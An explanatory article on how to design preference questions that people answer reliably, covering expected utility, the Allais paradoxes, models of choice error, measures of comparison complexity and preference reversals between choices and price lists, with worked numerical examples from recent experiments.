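# Designing preference questions that people can answer reliably

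## Preference questions, errors and risky choice

A preference query is a question used to find out what a person prefers. The simplest kind asks the person to choose between two options. Others ask for a rating, a price, or the probability at which two options become equally good. Economists use these questions to measure attitudes to risk and delay, and physicians use them to weigh a treatment against its side effects. People answer some preference questions consistently but contradict themselves on others, and contradictions become more common as the options become harder to compare. Researchers who study preference elicitation therefore look for questions that people can answer reliably and that still reveal something about the harder decisions behind them.

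Much of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. Gambles matter less to most people than jobs or medical treatments do, but they are useful for research because a well-developed theory specifies which pairs of questions should get the same answer. Experimenters can then count how often people answer them differently.

### Lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is any option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. A sure payment is a lottery with one outcome. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

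Suppose a person's utility for money equals the square root of the amount in dollars. The lottery above then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A sure $36 has a utility of 6, so she takes the $36, even though the lottery pays $50 on average. Her certainty equivalent for the lottery, the sure amount she considers exactly as good, is $25, because the square root of 25 is 5. Someone with a different utility function would have a different certainty equivalent. Expected utility theory constrains how the values of outcomes combine with probabilities, but it doesn't prescribe how much anyone should value money.

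John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Three of the axioms require, roughly, that a person can rank any two lotteries, that the rankings do not run in circles, and that small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference. The fourth, the independence axiom, has attracted most of the argument. It holds that a component shared by two lotteries should not affect the choice between them. Formally, take any lotteries L, M and N and any probability q greater than zero. A person prefers L to M if and only if she also prefers

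q·L + (1 − q)·N to q·M + (1 − q)·N.

Suppose a person chooses between L and M, but a coin that lands heads with probability q is tossed before her choice takes effect. On heads she receives the option she chose, and on tails she receives N regardless. Since her choice matters only on heads, she should choose as she would without the coin. Expected utility satisfies the axiom because mixing in N adds the same quantity, (1 − q) times the utility of N, to both sides of the comparison.

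### The two Allais patterns

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two sets of choices in which many people violate the axiom. The table gives the versions that textbooks usually print.

| Pattern | Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | With certainty | $1 million for sure | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
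| Common consequence | Without certainty | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Common ratio | With certainty | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Common ratio | Without certainty | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

In both patterns, people tend to take the safer option when it is certain and the riskier option when neither is certain. No utility function is consistent with these choices. If u is utility and the utility of nothing is set at zero, as the theory permits, choosing the sure million means that u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m). Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides gives 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m). But choosing the 10% chance of $5 million over the 11% chance of $1 million means the reverse, that 0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m). The two pairs differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options in a pair share, which is $1 million in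 one pair and nothing in the other. The statistician Leonard Savage showed this by writing the options out as a table of numbered tickets.

The arithmetic is shorter for the common-ratio pattern. One pair offers $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and the other divides both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. If u($3,000) exceeds 0.80·u($4,000), then a quarter of the first exceeds a quarter of the second, so under expected utility anyone who prefers the sure $3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. The dollar amounts come from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that 80% of subjects in that experiment took the sure $3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. Allais had used 100 million francs for certain against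 a 98% chance of 500 million, and then divided the chances by a hundred.

These patterns are common but far from universal. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the standard common-ratio effect in 59.4% of them, no effect in 30.1%, and the opposite effect in 10.5%. Across 81 designs, the same researchers found the standard common-consequence effect in 46.9% and the reverse in 19.8%. An experimenter's choice of payoffs, probabilities and wording can make either pattern appear, disappear or reverse.

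### Answers as preference plus error

So far the discussion has treated each answer as a direct report of a preference. It is not one. People often choose differently when they meet the same question twice within minutes, because they misread a number, weigh the outcomes differently, or press the wrong key. Researchers therefore model the probability of a choice. The most widely used model is the logit rule:

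P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[U(A) − U(B)]))

Here U is the value of each option, exp is the exponential function, and λ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and when λ is large she picks the better option almost every time. With λ = 1, she picks the better option 88% of the time if the values differ by 2 and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5. If the values are equal, she picks each option 50% of the time.

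Errors depend on how hard the options are to compare as well as on how close they are in value, which is the only factor under the logit rule. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) gave people repeated choices between lotteries, between delayed payments and between goods with several features. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their earlier answer on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest, and closeness in value could not fully explain the gap. Two questions that should get the same answer may therefore have quite different error rates.

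That difference can mislead anyone who compares the answers. Suppose that 30% of people prefer the riskier option in each of two equivalent questions, one written simply and one written in a complicated way. Errors occur 5% of the time on the simple question and 30% of the time on the complicated one. The share who choose the riskier option consists of those who prefer it and make no error, plus those who prefer the safer option and slip:

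- Simple question: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%
- Complicated question: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 42%

Each person's preference is the same in both questions. The ten-point gap appears because errors move the observed share towards 50%, and they move it further on the complicated question. A researcher with a thousand answers to each question would find the gap highly significant and might wrongly conclude that complexity makes people more willing to take risks.

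An experimenter cannot detect the problem from the choice percentages alone. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, argue that the experimenter must ask every question at least twice in the same session. If a person errs independently each time with probability e, her two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). In the example, 9.5% of people would contradict themselves on the simple question and 42% on the complicated one. The experimenter can use those rates to calculate error rates of 5% and 30%, then find the true share by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e. The result is 30% for both questions. As e approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero, so a question that people answer almost at random provides almost no information about their preferences, however many people answer it.

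The calculation assumes that preferences do not change during the session and that people who prefer the safer option err as often as people who prefer the riskier one. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca's fuller model allows the two error rates to differ, so the assumption that they are equal can be tested against the data. *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) shows how repeating questions makes this kind of test possible. Asking two questions once gives four possible combinations of answers, too few to distinguish true disagreement from error. Asking each question twice gives sixteen, enough to estimate the error rates and still check whether the model fits.

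### How much of the Allais patterns is error?

The British economist Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005 that noise could produce a common-ratio effect in people whose underlying preferences obey expected utility. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If a person follows the logit rule with λ = 1 and the sure payment is better by 2 units of expected utility, she chooses it 88% of the time. In the scaled-down pair, the safer option is better by only 0.5, and she chooses it 62% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will show the Allais combination (safe, then risky) on 33% of occasions and the opposite combination on 7%. Error alone produces this asymmetry, but it looks like a systematic violation of the independence axiom.

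McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. They asked 900 people online for valuations instead of choices and found no systematic common-ratio preference. When the same people then made ordinary choices, noise could produce the common-ratio effect even in those whose valuations showed no sign of such a preference.

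Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute the conclusion on two grounds. First, the result depends on where the noise enters. If a person's utilities for $3,000 and $4,000 fluctuate from moment to moment, but she applies expected utility correctly at each moment, then scaling down the probabilities doesn't change how often she chooses each option, so a difference between the two pairs does count against the theory. Second, logit noise can move the share choosing an option towards 50% but not past it, so they count a violation only when the majority preference reverses between the pairs. By that standard, 41% of the 143 published designs still show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse, while in the choice data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%.

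The stricter test suits a single person, or a group with similar preferences, better than a group with mixed preferences. In a mixed group, two thirds might prefer the safer option in both pairs, always choosing it when it is certain but choosing either option with equal probability in the scaled-down pair, while the remaining third always choose the riskier option. Support for the safer option then falls from two thirds to one third, so the majority choice changes even though everyone's underlying preferences fit expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider a case of this kind and reply that a test that allows for such errors can hardly reject anything. They simulated people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account in which people distort probabilities. The permissive test detected a violation of expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, compared with 9,727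 for the strict test.

Repeated questions are better than either test because they measure errors instead of relying on assumptions about them. Birnbaum and Schmidt used repeated questions and still found violations of expected utility after accounting for errors. Error therefore seems to inflate the common-ratio effect in many published experiments but not to fully explain the Allais patterns. The size of the remaining violations depends heavily on the payoffs and probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, varied both across a wide range and found regularities that neither expected utility nor any prominent alternative explains.

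### Why a complex answer may depart from simple ones

An interviewer might want to predict a man's hard choices from his easy ones. She learns that he prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, applies the independence axiom, and predicts that he will prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. Instead, he picks the 20% chance of $4,000. There are three different reasons her prediction may have failed.

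A person's answer to a preference question may be a random error. If so, they will often answer differently when asked again. If they err less than half the time, most of their answers over many repetitions will match their preference.

Complexity may instead bias a respondent's answers in a consistent direction, so that asking again brings the same distorted answer. Shubatt and Yang's model describes one way this happens. When people price a lottery by comparing it with a list of sure amounts, and find the comparison hard, their prices drift towards the middle of the list. They therefore overprice small chances of a prize and underprice large ones. When they are asked instead which chance of the prize would match a sure amount, the distortion reverses. A stable attitude to risk would not change direction with the format of the question, so such a reversal is good evidence of bias. For a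 direct choice between two options, the model predicts noise without this drift.

A person may also care about a feature of the whole option that none of its parts has alone. In Allais's pair with the certain million, the riskier option includes a 1% chance of going home with nothing after refusing a fortune, and someone might reasonably dread that outcome. Without the shared 89% chance of a million, neither option is certain, and the dread disappears because the person would probably have won nothing anyway. Decision theorists still disagree about whether a choice made for this reason is a mistake. The same structure occurs outside gambling. A parent might accept a job with night shifts, or one with a long commute, but refuse a job with both because the two together would leave no waking hours with a child.

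Simpler questions reduce random error and bias from complexity by keeping the interviewer within a person's reliable range, the set of questions that the person answers consistently and without distortion from their difficulty. But simplification can do harm when a consideration applies only to the option as a whole, because the interviewer may remove the part that mattered. She won't be able to tell this from the answers. The parent can answer every question about night shifts alone, and every question about commuting alone, without contradiction, and an interviewer who adds up those answers will still wrongly predict that the parent takes the job.

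## What makes a preference question hard to answer

To stay within a person's reliable range, an interviewer has to know in advance which questions will be hard. The complexity of the individual options is often a poor guide, because the person has to judge the difference between them. Two lotteries with six outcomes each may differ in only one respect, which makes them easier to compare than two simple options that have nothing in common.

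### Value differences and trade-offs

In Shubatt and Yang's model of this idea, a person comparing x with y gets only a noisy impression of which option is better. The precision of that impression, τ (tau), depends on the pair. She picks the better option with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At τ = 0 she is guessing, and as τ grows the probability approaches 1.

Precision rises with the value-dissimilarity ratio:

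ratio = |U(x) − U(y)| / d(x, y)

The numerator is the difference in value, and the denominator measures how different the options' features are. For options with several attributes, let βₖ be the weight that the person gives to attribute k. Then

U(x) = Σ βₖxₖ and d(x, y) = Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|.

Advantages and disadvantages cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator. If x has advantages over y worth A in total and disadvantages worth D, the ratio is |A − D| / (A + D). It equals 0 when the two offset exactly and 1 when one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

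A customer uses 10 gigabytes of data a month and pays $10.95 plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A rival plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte would save her $10 on data and add 5 cents in fixed fees. Her net saving divided by the sum of these two differences is 9.95/10.05, or 0.99. Another plan, at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte, would save her $28.50 on data and add $21.05 in fixed fees. She would still save $7.45, but the ratio is only 7.45/49.55, or 0.15, because she has to weigh a large saving against a large increase in fees.

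The formula also implies that a question becomes easier when the options differ on fewer attributes. Suppose three attributes count equally, and x scores (10, 7, 9) against (3, 15, 5) for y. The totals are 26 and 23, the distance is 19, and the ratio is 0.16. Now replace x with (3, 14, 9), which has the same total but matches y on the first attribute. The distance drops to 5 and the ratio rises to 0.60. The respondent no longer has to offset a 7-point lead for x on the first attribute against an 8-point deficit on the second.

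### A sure amount can be the harder comparison

For lotteries, the model compares payoffs in order from worst to best:

d(x, y) = ∫₀¹ |u(Fₓ⁻¹(q)) − u(Fᵧ⁻¹(q))| dq

Here Fₓ⁻¹(q) is the payoff at the fraction q of lottery x's distribution, counting up from the lowest payoff. Numbered tickets, which Savage used for the Allais choices, make the formula concrete. We can write each lottery as 100 tickets, sort each set from the lowest payoff to the highest, and compare the two lotteries ticket by ticket.

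Shubatt and Yang give an example with three options. Lottery x pays $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise. Option x′ pays $9 for sure. Lottery y pays $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise.

| Tickets | x | x′ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | $3 | $9 | $3.20 |
| 76–80 | $27 | $9 | $3.20 |
| 81–100 | $27 | $9 | $20 |

Suppose utility is linear, so that each dollar counts the same. Both x and x′ are worth $9 on average and y is worth $6.56, so each beats y by $2.44. The distances are quite different:

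- x and y: 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 23.80 + 0.20 × 7 = 2.74, for a ratio of 0.89
- x′ and y: 0.80 × 5.80 + 0.20 × 11 = 6.84, for a ratio of 0.36

Lottery x nearly dominates y, paying 20 cents less on the lower tickets and at least as much on the rest. The sure $9 is much better than y on 80 tickets and much worse on the other 20, so the person has to weigh a likely gain against a possible loss. Although no option is simpler than a sure $9, the model predicts that people will find it harder than x to compare with y.

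The size of the effect depends on how the ratio r translates into choices. Shubatt and Yang use the formula

P(better option) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ,

where κ (kappa) is the rate of slips that remains under dominance and γ (gamma) sets the curvature. With the values they estimated for lottery choices under linear utility, κ = 0.15 and γ = 0.77, people would choose x over y 79% of the time and x′ over y only 60% of the time. The logit rule would predict the same rate for both, since the difference in value is the same.

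The two rules also give different predictions about the common-ratio pattern. Loomes's explanation relies on the smaller difference in value between the scaled-down options. But dividing the chances by four divides both the difference in value and the distance between the lotteries by four. With linear utility, the sure $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 differ by $200 in value and by $1,400 in distance, while the scaled-down pair differs by $50 and $350. The ratio of value difference to distance is 0.14 for both pairs, so the predicted choice rates are identical, and the same holds for any other utility function. If errors follow this ratio, they cannot produce a common-ratio effect in direct choices. The model also assumes expected utility, so it cannot explain the effect in any other way. How much of the Allais evidence to attribute to error therefore depends on which account of error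 is right.

### Evidence from repeated choices

Shubatt and Yang's repeated-choice experiments used phone plans with two to four charges as the goods with several features. Participants chose plans for an imaginary customer whose usage they knew, and they could earn more by saving her more money. Each of these questions had a right answer, and the experimenters knew exactly how much better it was. The delayed payments were between $1 and $40, due up to two years later. The lottery test used existing data on nearly 10,000 problems.

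People contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated phone-plan questions when one plan came close to dominating the other, and more than four times as often when the plans were furthest from that. The results for delayed payments were almost the same. For lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%, but these figures are harder to interpret because participants saw the repeated questions back to back and could copy their last answer.

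The phone-plan experiment gives the best evidence that closeness in value does not explain these results, because the difference in value there is a known sum of money. Controlling for this difference left the estimated effect of the ratio on mistakes unchanged. For lotteries and delayed payments, people's values are estimates, but the ratio still predicted contradictions under several models of preference. It also predicted "errors" in those two settings, but this is weaker evidence, because an error there means a choice that departs from the same estimated preferences used to calculate the ratio.

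The model explained 72% of the variation in choice rates across lottery problems, compared with 59% for a version of prospect theory with twice as many fitted parameters. For phone plans it explained 36%, about 70% of the variation that flexible machine-learning models could predict from the same features.

The data support the general idea more firmly than the exact formula. Other ways of measuring distance fitted the phone-plan choices about equally well. Shubatt and Yang prefer a sum of absolute differences because other measures can predict that a trade-off is easier than a case of dominance. For example, if three attributes are weighted equally, (4, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 3) are both better than (0, 0, 0) by 4, but only the first dominates it. The straight-line distance from (0, 0, 0) is 4 for the first and about 3.7 for the second, so this measure predicts that the second comparison is easier.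 The data strongly rejected such predictions.

### Predicting errors from a problem's features

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, used people's mistakes to identify the features that make lottery choices hard. They asked 1,148 people which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran each one 100,000 times. A correct answer could earn $10. The average error rate across 2,220 problems was 27%. The researchers screened 46 features of the problems, kept a handful that predicted errors well, and combined them into an index that gives the predicted error rate for any new problem.

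The strongest predictor of errors was excess dissimilarity, the distance between two lotteries minus the difference in their expected values. It equals twice the smaller of A and D, so it measures how much there is to trade off. In the earlier example it is $0.30 for x and y and $4.40 for x′ and y. Unlike the ratio, it grows with the stakes. Errors were also more common when neither lottery dominated, when payoffs were large, when losses were possible, and when a probability was itself drawn at random from a range. More outcomes also raised errors, but mattered much less than excess dissimilarity.

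Two of their problems show the difference. In one, people chose between $25 for sure and a lottery with a 99% chance of $18 and a 1% chance of $33. In the other, the choice was between $26 for sure and a lottery with a 75% chance of $8 and a 25% chance of $52. Each lottery has two outcomes and pays about $7 less on average than the sure payment, but 9% of people took the first lottery and 42% took the second. Some of that 42% may have liked the risk, so the figure isn't a pure error rate.

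Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to choices in which people picked the lottery they wanted for themselves. The data covered about one million decisions in 11,000 problems. Most of the data came from the psychologist Joshua Peterson and colleagues, whose participants faced each problem five times. From the least to the most complex problems, the share of participants who contradicted themselves at least once rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices of the lottery with the higher expected value fell by 39 points.

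They conclude that complexity explains more error than closeness to indifference does. The index accounted for 30% of the variation in contradictions across problems, while the difference in value under a fitted prospect theory model accounted for 3%. For choices that departed from that model's predictions, the figures were 36% and 20%. Part of this gap may be a measurement problem, because the model assigned everyone the same preferences and so could miss the problems on which a particular person was nearly indifferent. The comparison also depends on which problems the experimenters included, since closeness could explain little in a set made up entirely of near-ties. But the phone-plan experiment doesn't have the measurement problem, and there too the difference in value added almost nothing to the ratio's predictions.

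Errors of this kind can distort estimates of someone's attitude to risk even when the errors favour neither option. Enke and Shubatt fitted a utility function of the form x^α to choices between a lottery and a sure payment, where α below 1 indicates risk aversion and α above 1 indicates a taste for risk. They estimated α at 0.77 using only problems in which the lottery had the higher expected value, and at 1.04 using only problems in which it had the lower. Noise pushes the share of choices going to each option towards 50%, so people look too cautious when the lottery is the better option on average and too bold when it is the worse one. Most experiments offer lotteries that are at least as good on average as the sure payment, so the researchers suspect that published estimates overstate risk aversion over small sums. An interviewer who wants to measure risk attitudes should therefore include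 both lotteries that are better on average than the sure payment and lotteries that are worse.

### Complexity in a single lottery

Sometimes a person has to evaluate a lottery with no second lottery beside it, and then there is no pair to put into the ratio. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, defines a single lottery's complexity as its distance from the nearest sure outcome:

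C(p) = minₓ E[d(x, Y)]

Here Y is the outcome of lottery p, E is the average over the possible values of Y, and d measures how different two outcomes seem to the person. If d is the difference in dollars, the nearest sure outcome is the lottery's median, and C is the average distance from that median. An even chance of winning or losing $100 scores 100. A lottery with a hundred equally likely payoffs between a 50-cent loss and a 50-cent gain scores about 0.25, because every payoff is close to zero. Measures based on the number of possible outcomes give the second lottery the higher score.

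Principi proves that a person's ranking of lotteries by complexity satisfies seven axioms exactly when some distance d represents it in this way. The ranking also determines d up to a choice of units, because the complexity of an even chance of two outcomes is half the distance between them. So one lottery can meaningfully be called twice as complex as another. Principi uses this to extend the measure to pairs of lotteries, by adding their two scores or taking the larger.

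Applied to the three options above, that extension contradicts Shubatt and Yang. The scores are 6 for x, 0 for x′ and 3.36 for y. Adding them gives 9.36 for the pair x and y and 3.36 for the pair x′ and y, so comparing y with x′, the sure $9, should be easier. Taking the larger score in each pair instead of adding them gives the same order. With linear utility, both theories measure distance in the same way, but Principi measures it from the nearest sure amount, while Shubatt and Yang measure it from the other option.

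For choices between two options, the evidence favours the second approach. In Enke and Shubatt's data, the spread of payoffs within each lottery predicted errors on its own, but not once the regression included excess dissimilarity. Principi reports no experiment and treats the link between complexity and noise as an extra assumption. Principi's measure is better suited to lotteries that people judge one at a time. Enke and Shubatt's index for single lotteries relies most on variance, which is also a measure of spread.

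Researchers also disagree about how people respond to complex lotteries. Principi's model subtracts a penalty for complexity from expected utility, so it predicts that people avoid complex lotteries. Enke and Shubatt found no such avoidance in direct choices. Complexity made people choose a lottery less often when it was better than the sure payment and more often when it was worse, as noise would. Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, reanalysed an experiment in which complexity meant the number of outcomes. For most subjects, a model in which people draw on a set of simple rules predicted choices better than expectation-based models with an added aversion to complexity. They suggest that people fall back on such rules when complexity is extreme. If that is right, some very hard questions will get consistent answers, because a person who looks only at the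 largest prize will choose the same way each time.

### Signs of difficulty that need no formula

An interviewer can also look for difficulty by repeating a question to see whether the answer changes, timing the response, or asking how sure the person is. Enke and the economist Thomas Graeber use the term "cognitive uncertainty" for people's doubt about which decision is best for them. In Enke and Shubatt's version of the measure, people made a choice and then stated, as a percentage, how certain they were that they had picked the option they actually preferred.

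All three signs fall as the value-dissimilarity ratio rises. The table shows how much each one falls between ratios of 0 and 1, estimated from straight lines that Shubatt and Yang fitted to their data.

| Sign of difficulty | Phone plans | Lotteries | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions on repetition | 19 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Stated uncertainty | 12 points | 19 points | 7 points |
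| Response time | 43% | 26% | 14% |

Contradictory answers to a repeated question are the most direct evidence of error. But repeating every question doubles the number of questions, people may remember their first answer, and a bias that affects both answers the same way goes undetected.

Response time is easy to record, but many things affect it. A plan with four charges takes longer to read than a plan with two, even if one of the plans is plainly better. People also take longer when the options are close in value. For delayed payments, the effect of the ratio on response time fell by about half once Shubatt and Yang controlled for the estimated difference in value.

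Asking people how uncertain they are takes one extra question. In the task with right answers, Enke and Shubatt could compare people's stated uncertainty with their actual mistakes. On average, participants thought they had an 18% chance of being wrong, but they were wrong 27% of the time. Across problems, stated uncertainty and error rates had a correlation of 0.49. Stated uncertainty is therefore a fair guide to which questions are harder, but it understates how often people are wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a confident answer should carry more weight than a hesitant one.

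These signs appear only after someone has answered. An interviewer can pilot her questions on other people and drop the ones that cause trouble, which works as long as the same questions are hard for everyone.

### The ratio depends on the preferences being sought

Predicting difficulty in advance requires the ratio, and calculating the ratio requires the person's utility function. That function is what the interviewer is trying to find out. The three options from earlier show how much can depend on it:

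| Utility of money | Ratio for x and y | Ratio for x′ and y |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Square root | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Logarithm | 0.55 | 0.68 |

For someone with linear utility, the comparison with the sure $9 is much harder than the other one. The gap is smaller with square-root utility. With logarithmic utility, which implies strong risk aversion over such small sums, the comparison with the sure $9 becomes the easier one, because the chance of $27 counts for less and a safe $9 looks clearly better than a probable $3.20. An interviewer who assumed linear utility and wanted to ask a very cautious person the easier question would therefore choose the wrong one.

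The circularity is less serious when a whole population answers many questions. Shubatt and Yang prove that, under their model, a full set of choice rates determines both the utility function and how the ratio translates into errors, so a researcher can estimate the two together. For small sums of money, expected value is also a good substitute for utility. Ratios calculated from expected values correlated at 0.98 with those calculated from the utility function that best fitted the lottery data. Shubatt and Yang's estimate of the curvature lies between linear and square-root utility, and the order of the two comparisons above stays the same throughout that range.

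Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes it hard to see which lottery pays more on average also makes it hard to see which one you prefer, since both tasks require combining payoffs with probabilities. They don't assume that people want to maximise expected value. Their evidence is indirect, in that the index built from mistakes about expected value had a correlation of 0.49 with the uncertainty people stated when choosing for themselves.

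Neither substitution extends easily beyond choices about money. An interviewer can't calculate the expected value of a job or a course of treatment without knowing how the person weighs its features. In the phone-plan experiment, the weights were known only because the experimenters supplied the customer's data usage. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one has her own weights, so the interviewer has to start from a guess, perhaps based on other patients, and revise it as she answers.

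Dominance is the exception, because a person can recognise it knowing only that she prefers more money to less. She should take the dominant lottery whatever her attitude to risk, so her answer reveals nothing about that attitude, though it can show whether she is paying attention. The ratio is 1 in every such case, so all these questions are equally easy under the model.

People don't find all choices with a dominant option equally easy. One of Enke and Shubatt's problems offered $2 for sure against a lottery whose best outcome was $1.50, and only 4% chose the lottery. Dominance is harder to see when one lottery pays $20 with a 30% chance and $10 with a 30% chance, and another pays $20 with a 25% chance and $10 with a 33% chance. The first lottery dominates because it gives a 30% chance of at least $20, against 25%, and a 60% chance of at least $10, against 58%. But the second has the better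 chance of exactly $10, so there seems to be a trade-off. To see that there isn't, a person has to add up the chances from the top prize down, and nothing on the page prompts her to do so. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure leaves out how visible dominance is. Birnbaum has designed gambles in which the way the branches are written hides dominance from many people.

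## Asking for a choice instead of a rating or a price

The form of the answer also affects how hard a question is. To find out which of two options someone prefers, an interviewer can ask them to choose between the two or to rate each one, say from 1 to 7. She can also ask for an equivalent of each option, such as its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount they would value equally), and see which is higher. If people had stable preferences and reported them without error, these three methods would never produce opposite rankings of two options.

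Experimenters often collect certainty equivalents with a multiple price list. Each row offers a choice between the lottery and a sure amount, and the sure amounts fall from one row to the next. Most people take the money in the top rows and switch to the lottery further down, so their certainty equivalent lies between the amounts on either side of the switch. A price list is therefore a set of choices, but people see them all together, which seems to affect what they choose. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people typically took the safer option more often when they met a choice on its own than when it was one row of a list.

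### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite combination was much rarer.

Shubatt and Yang use a pair of this kind: a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50. Both bets pay about $4.47 on average. Suppose a woman chooses the 94% chance of $4.75, but says it is worth $4 to her and the other bet is worth $6. Taken literally, her answers are circular, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one but values the riskier one at $2 more.

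Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preference here to measure and construct one when asked, in a way that depends on the question. Other researchers still assumed that preferences are stable and blamed the measurement, usually the price. Shubatt and Yang take this second view, arguing that prices contain a predictable error that choices lack.

### Why prices drift towards the centre of the list

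In this model, a person filling in a price list knows how the prices compare with each other but has only a noisy impression of how the lottery compares with each price. She switches at the right row when her impressions are clear. When they are faint, she relies instead on knowing that the lottery's value lies somewhere within the list's range of prices.

Number the prices from 1 for the highest to n for the lowest, and let R be the first row in which she takes the lottery, with R = n + 1 if she never does. If she can't compare the lottery with any of the prices, she has no reason to favour one position over another, and her expected switching point is the average of all of them:

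E[R] = (n + 2) / 2

With nine prices, the answer is 5.5, whatever the lottery is worth. If the prices run from $9 down to $1, the respondent's average valuation of the lottery is $5. If they run from $18 down to $2 in $2 steps, her average valuation of the same lottery is $10.

Real comparisons are rarely that hard, so the drift is usually partial, and its size depends on how hard the lottery is to compare with money. With linear utility, each of the two bets above is worth about $1.47 more than a sure $3. But the value-dissimilarity ratio is 0.80 for the safer bet and 0.23 for the riskier one, because a 19% chance of $23.50 is very different from a sure payment. The riskier bet's price should therefore drift further.

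The price for the riskier bet also starts further from the centre of its list. Shubatt and Yang assume a list that runs from zero to the bet's own prize, which puts the centre at $11.75 for the riskier bet and about $2.38 for the safer one. To someone with square-root utility, the riskier bet is worth $0.85 and the safer one $4.20. If her price for the riskier bet moves a third of the way to the centre of its list, and her price for the safer bet moves a tenth of the way, she states $4.48 for the riskier bet and $4.02 for the safer one. Her prices then rank the riskier bet higher, although she still prefers the safer one.

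A direct choice between the bets involves no list, so answers can't drift toward the centre of one. Choices in this model are noisy but unbiased, meaning that a person most often picks the option she prefers.

### Stating a probability instead of a sum of money

If the error comes from comparing an unlikely prize with sure money, then changing the comparison should change the error. Asking for a probability equivalent changes the comparison. The interviewer fixes a prize of $24 and asks what chance of winning it would be exactly as good as the bet. A 19% chance of $23.50 is now easy to value because it is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24, while the 94% chance of $4.75 becomes hard to value.

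Shubatt and Yang ran this comparison with 151 people. Each person chose between pairs of bets and valued every bet on price lists. The experimenters randomly assigned people to state these values as either sums of money (certainty equivalents) or probabilities (probability equivalents). When choosing, people favoured the safer bets by a wide margin. On average, those who stated sums of money valued the riskier bets more highly, which is the classic reversal. Those who stated probabilities valued the safer bets more highly, in line with the choices. The medians showed almost the same pattern.

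People's uncertainty followed the same pattern. Those who stated sums of money were 56% more uncertain about the riskier bets than about the safer ones, while those who stated probabilities were 16% less uncertain about the riskier bets. Among people who stated sums of money, the more uncertain half reversed their preferences about 16 percentage points more often, but a gap of that size could fairly easily arise by chance in a sample this small.

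A parallel experiment with 152 people replaced risk with delay. People tended to choose $8.25 in 30 days over $27 in 750 days, but put a higher present value on the $27. When they stated the delay at which $27.50 would be exactly as good as each option, their average answers matched their choices. Explanations of preference reversals that depend on how people feel about risk, such as regret over a losing bet, don't predict this pattern.

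The agreement between probability equivalents and choices should be interpreted carefully, because the model implies that probability equivalents are also distorted, but in favour of the safer bet. With linear utility, both bets are as good as a 19% chance of $24. For the safer bet, every chance from zero to 94% is a possible answer, and the centre of that range is 47%. Someone who was indifferent between the bets would therefore tend to state a higher chance for the safer one. The experimenters had picked bets for which their earlier estimates implied a preference for the safer one, so the distortion pushed answers towards the preference people already had. The same question could create a reversal among people who preferred the riskier bet.

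### Probability weighting that changes direction

People who state certainty equivalents usually overvalue small chances of a prize and undervalue large ones. The same drift would produce this pattern. Prospect theory attributes it to how people weight probabilities, with a 5% chance feeling like more than 5% and a 95% chance feeling like less than 95%.

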